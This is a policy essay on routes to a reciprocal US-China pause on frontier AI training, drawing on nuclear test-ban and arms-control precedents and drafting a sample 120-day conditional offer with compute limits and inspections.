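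The 2025 order is the best evidence that Trump might accept a pause on AI. He stopped American biological research that he considered too dangerous, without waiting for Chinese laboratories to stop theirs. But that field was small, few investors cared about it, and the government paid for much of the research, whereas frontier AI companies pay for their own training. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded biological research. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a strategy for that research, and told them to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the power to act. Nearly all the AI work that matters is private, so he would face that lack of power from the start.

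Informal understandings also break easily. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 2015 Barack Obama agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme as a political commitment, and in 2018 Trump withdrew from it.

An understanding on AI would probably fail first in the United States. If Meta or xAI kept training, Trump would have a doubtful legal case for stopping the company and no grant to withdraw from it, and Xi could fairly say that the American side was not keeping its word.

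### A law that depends on China

In 1992 Congress passed a conditional halt to American nuclear tests against the president's wishes. Senators Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, wrote the amendment. It barred all tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 over about three years, mainly to make warheads safer. After 30 September 1996 it allowed none "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the enacted clause.

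In June the House had voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which would have ended if the president certified that Russia or another former Soviet state had conducted a test. By July the Senate amendment had 52 co-sponsors (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The Senate passed it in August by 68 to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour (Los Angeles Times, *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*).

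President George H. W. Bush had threatened a veto, and it probably would have held, since the House passed the final text by 224 to 151, 26 votes short of two-thirds. He signed the bill largely because Democrats had attached the test ban to spending that included the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and he needed Texas to win re-election. A senior Republican gave that explanation anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*. Bush's *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992) called the test ban "highly objectionable" because it made American testing depend on another country's actions rather than on American security needs.

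These numbers are somewhat encouraging for supporters of an AI pause. In 1992, 17 of the 40 Republican senators who voted defied their president. In 2027, if the Democrats stay united, overriding Trump would take 11 of 44 Republican senators and at most 31 of 173 House Republicans, a smaller share of the president's party.

Circumstances were much more favourable in 1992, however. Russia and France had already stopped testing, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Representative Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, said its collapse had "forced the deciding votes". Carroll (1992), who supported the ban, reported that at least 70% of Americans polled had favoured a halt since 1982, so strong public support had not been enough for ten years. In 2027 Congress would be asking American companies to stop before China had, or in the hope that China would too.

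The law was also simpler to enforce because it cut off money for tests that only the government carried out. To pause AI development at private companies, Congress would have to define a training run, create penalties and give an agency the power to inspect data centres.

A 2027 bill could start from the Sanders-Casar pause and add a condition about China. It would have to specify what happens when nobody knows whether China has stopped. The 1992 wording barred American tests unless another country tested, so a pause modeled on it would require the United States to stop first. Alternatively, the pause could begin only once an official certified that China had stopped. That would answer the objection that the United States was restraining itself alone, but Trump could block the pause by preventing the certification.

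The clause should also name the country whose conduct matters. The exception in the 1992 nuclear testing ban applied to a test by any foreign state, so India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 were enough to lift the ban. The halt has continued because successive presidents, including Trump in his 2018 nuclear review, chose to observe it. If an AI law were as loosely worded, a large training run in France could end a pause that was meant to depend on China's conduct.

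Sponsors would then need a bill that Trump wanted to sign. They could not use budget reconciliation, which avoids a filibuster, because it is limited to provisions mainly about taxes and spending. A spending bill or the annual defence bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, but presidents are reluctant to veto either. The nearest equivalent to the super collider is probably federal preemption of state AI laws, which Trump has sought since 2025. Offering it would lose Democratic votes, since many Democrats want states to keep their power to regulate AI. Trump also has less to lose from a veto than Bush did, because the Constitution bars him from another term.

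A veto is therefore the most likely point of failure. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, and its survey of the bills awaiting the new Congress includes none that would make an American pause depend on China's conduct. The survey includes Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place.

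A Congress without the votes for a halt could copy a smaller part of the 1992 law, which required the president to report by the following March on his plans for a comprehensive test ban treaty by September 1996. A similar clause could require a plan for a verified AI pause with China, including how inspectors would check compliance. Because the clause would not stop any company's work, it would be much harder to oppose on the grounds that it helps China.

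### A treaty or an agreement approved by statute

A formal agreement would be the slowest route, but it would give China the firmest commitment. American and Chinese negotiators would agree on a text with technical annexes on thresholds and inspections. The president would sign it and submit it either to the Senate as a treaty or to both chambers as an ordinary bill. Congress would also have to pass rules binding the companies, because a treaty alone might not bind them. The president would bring the agreement into force only after these steps.

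The statutory route needs votes from four Republican senators and the treaty route needs eleven, so a president would probably choose the statute. Richard Nixon did so in 1972 with the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. Each government used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. Congress approved the agreement by joint resolution and asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower numbers than the Soviet Union. Senators worried about falling behind China in AI could ask for something similar.

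Treaties have a mixed record in the Senate. In October 1992 it approved the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which had detailed inspections, by 93 to 6. Seven years later it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 48 to 51, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had already stopped testing, and the treaty would have bound its rivals to do the same, but some senators feared it would harm national security. A reciprocal AI treaty could meet the same resistance even during a successful informal pause.

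The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a compute limit because it bans underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 but brought it into force only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure explosions. A limit on training compute would also raise the question of whose measurements to accept.

A 1961 law, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, might require the president to involve Congress. It forbids any action that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with authority from Congress. The law would not apply to a non-binding understanding, which creates no obligation. It probably would not apply to a binding pause on commercial training either, because a model that a private company trains for sale is not obviously an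 American armament. It could apply if the pause also covered models that the Pentagon trained for itself. It would more clearly apply to a binding version of the human-control understanding, which would limit how American forces could use their weapons. Courts seldom decide such disputes, so the law would mainly give senators an argument for demanding a vote.

Time is the biggest obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years to negotiate the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Its successor, New START, took about a year, plus eight months for Senate approval, but its negotiators had two decades of experience with inspections to draw on. Chinese and American negotiators have no such experience with data centres. Over two years, companies might find ways to get the same capability with far less compute, which would make the agreement's compute threshold out of date.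 An agreement approved by Congress would therefore work better for making a short pause permanent than for starting one.

### Conditions that all three share

| Condition | State in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A president who thinks the risk is serious | Unmet | Trump says the danger is overstated and manageable |
| Evidence that China would comply | Unmet | Neither government has reported any discussion of a halt |
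| Inspectors in American laboratories and data centres | Partly met | Some companies have admitted outside evaluators, with less access than they promised, and no foreign inspector has been admitted |
| Consent from the companies, or a way to compel them | Partly met | OpenAI and Anthropic want limits that also bind their rivals, but neither supports a pause and no law imposes one |
| A rule for resuming | Unmet | The bills that contain one are not law, and none refers to China |

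The president's view matters most, because he could start work on the other four conditions by asking for it. On 13 September, Trump argued that winning the race would itself help to address the technology's dangers (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On that view, a pause would make the country less safe. His 2025 order on virus research suggests that he can be persuaded a technology is too dangerous to continue, and a new president in January 2029 might need less persuading.

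"Partly met" is generous for the progress on inspectors, because China has no reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies chose to admit. When reporters asked about working with China on AI in late September, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was rejecting joint work on the technology and was not asked about inspections. But the same objection would apply to inspections, because an inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped training will learn something about how it trains. The United States could not expect access to Chinese data centres without granting China the same access to its own.

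The nuclear test halt also shows why evidence of Chinese compliance is hard to get. Nobody disputes that China stopped large tests in 1996, but American officials have questioned whether China and Russia observe the ban on very small explosions. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies finding that the two countries may interpret the rules differently. With AI, the equivalent dispute would be over training runs just below the threshold, or over what counts as one run. Negotiators could reduce it by defining how to measure a run before the pause began.

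### What a conditional offer could say

The United States could offer China a pause without waiting for all five conditions, provided that the first stage was short. An offer might read:

1. For 120 days from a date that both governments announce, neither will let anyone under its jurisdiction train a model beyond 10^26 operations, counting pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.
2. Companies may keep existing models in service. They may retrain them to repair faults, using no more than 10^24 operations for each repair.
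3. Within 30 days, each government will give the other a list of data centres with computing power equal to 5,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips.
4. Either government may question activity at any site. The other will answer within seven days and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, will admit inspectors from a country that both accept. The inspectors may read power and computing records but not model weights.
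5. If one government breaks the limit or refuses an inspection, the other may resume at once.
6. The pause ends on day 120 unless both governments renew it. Neither will renew it until inspectors have begun work at the listed sites in both countries.
7. The offer creates no legal obligation. If the pause is renewed, the president will ask Congress for a law that applies only while China complies.

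The length of the first period is based on what satellites can detect. The smallest site they reliably detect, with about 10,000 H100s, would need about 119 days to reach 10^26 operations at full rated speed, so a smaller hidden site could not finish a forbidden run before the period ended. The margin is thinner for newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity, and disappears if China can combine several hidden sites. A secret run that began on the first day could also finish soon after a renewal, which is why the sixth clause requires inspectors by then.

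The repair allowance addresses an objection the Bush administration raised in 1992. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* argued that a one-year halt to testing would delay safety improvements to nuclear weapons. In response, Congress allowed the safety tests. An AI pause without a similar exception would leave known faults in models that millions of people use.

A common threshold would somewhat favour China. A Chinese company whose largest model was below 10^26 operations could keep working towards the limit, while an American company above it would have to wait. A freeze at each country's present level would avoid that, but Washington would first need to know China's level. A four-month pause would be shorter than ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, so China's advantage seems acceptable in return for a rule that both sides could check.

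Most objections officials have raised to a pause would not apply to this offer. If China kept training, as Pentagon officials and Vance expected or feared, the American pause would end. The offer would also address Trump's November complaint, quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, by giving China a guardrail. A four-month pause that China matched would be very unlikely to leave the United States in the distant second place he wants to avoid.

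Other objections would remain. The offer creates no world body, but it does control AI development, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit he would not accept such controls. His reluctance to open American work to China would apply to the fourth and sixth clauses. If he is right that the fears are a hoax, or that the winner takes everything, he has no reason to make the offer.

Bush's complaint that American policy would depend on another country's actions applies to every reciprocal pause. It is a weak objection from officials who cite China as their reason for not stopping, because their policy already depends on what China does.

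A public offer would test the claim that China will not stop, so the US government would learn something even if China refused. The risks for the administration are that Xi might accept and that, by making the offer, it would concede that the danger is real.

### What a serious accident would change

Many observers expect governments to act only after a disaster. Garekar judged in September that neither major legislation nor global cooperation was likely before one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would keep costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

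The 2014 pause on virus research gives that view some support. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu. Nobody died, but the incidents proved that careful institutions made mistakes, and officials paused funding for the research within months.

The AI incidents of 2026 have had a weaker effect. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the administration had obtained only a voluntary accord. According to The Straits Times, Bessent treats AI-enabled cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. A larger attack that investigators traced to a Chinese model would strengthen his argument, and Washington would probably respond with tighter chip controls and faster development at home.

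An accident with an American model could also go badly. If the model's agents damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, particularly if the developer needed a week to work out what had happened, as OpenAI did in July. If the damage were in the United States, voters would want an immediate halt at home, whatever China did.

A reciprocal pause would be most likely after an accident that both Washington and Beijing believed their own companies could have caused, and that nobody could mistake for an attack. They would also need a draft agreement ready. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. Washington and Beijing have not announced a draft agreement on AI. If a serious accident happened this winter,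 the most detailed pause plan in Congress would be the Sanders-Casar bill or its successor, which would stop only American companies.
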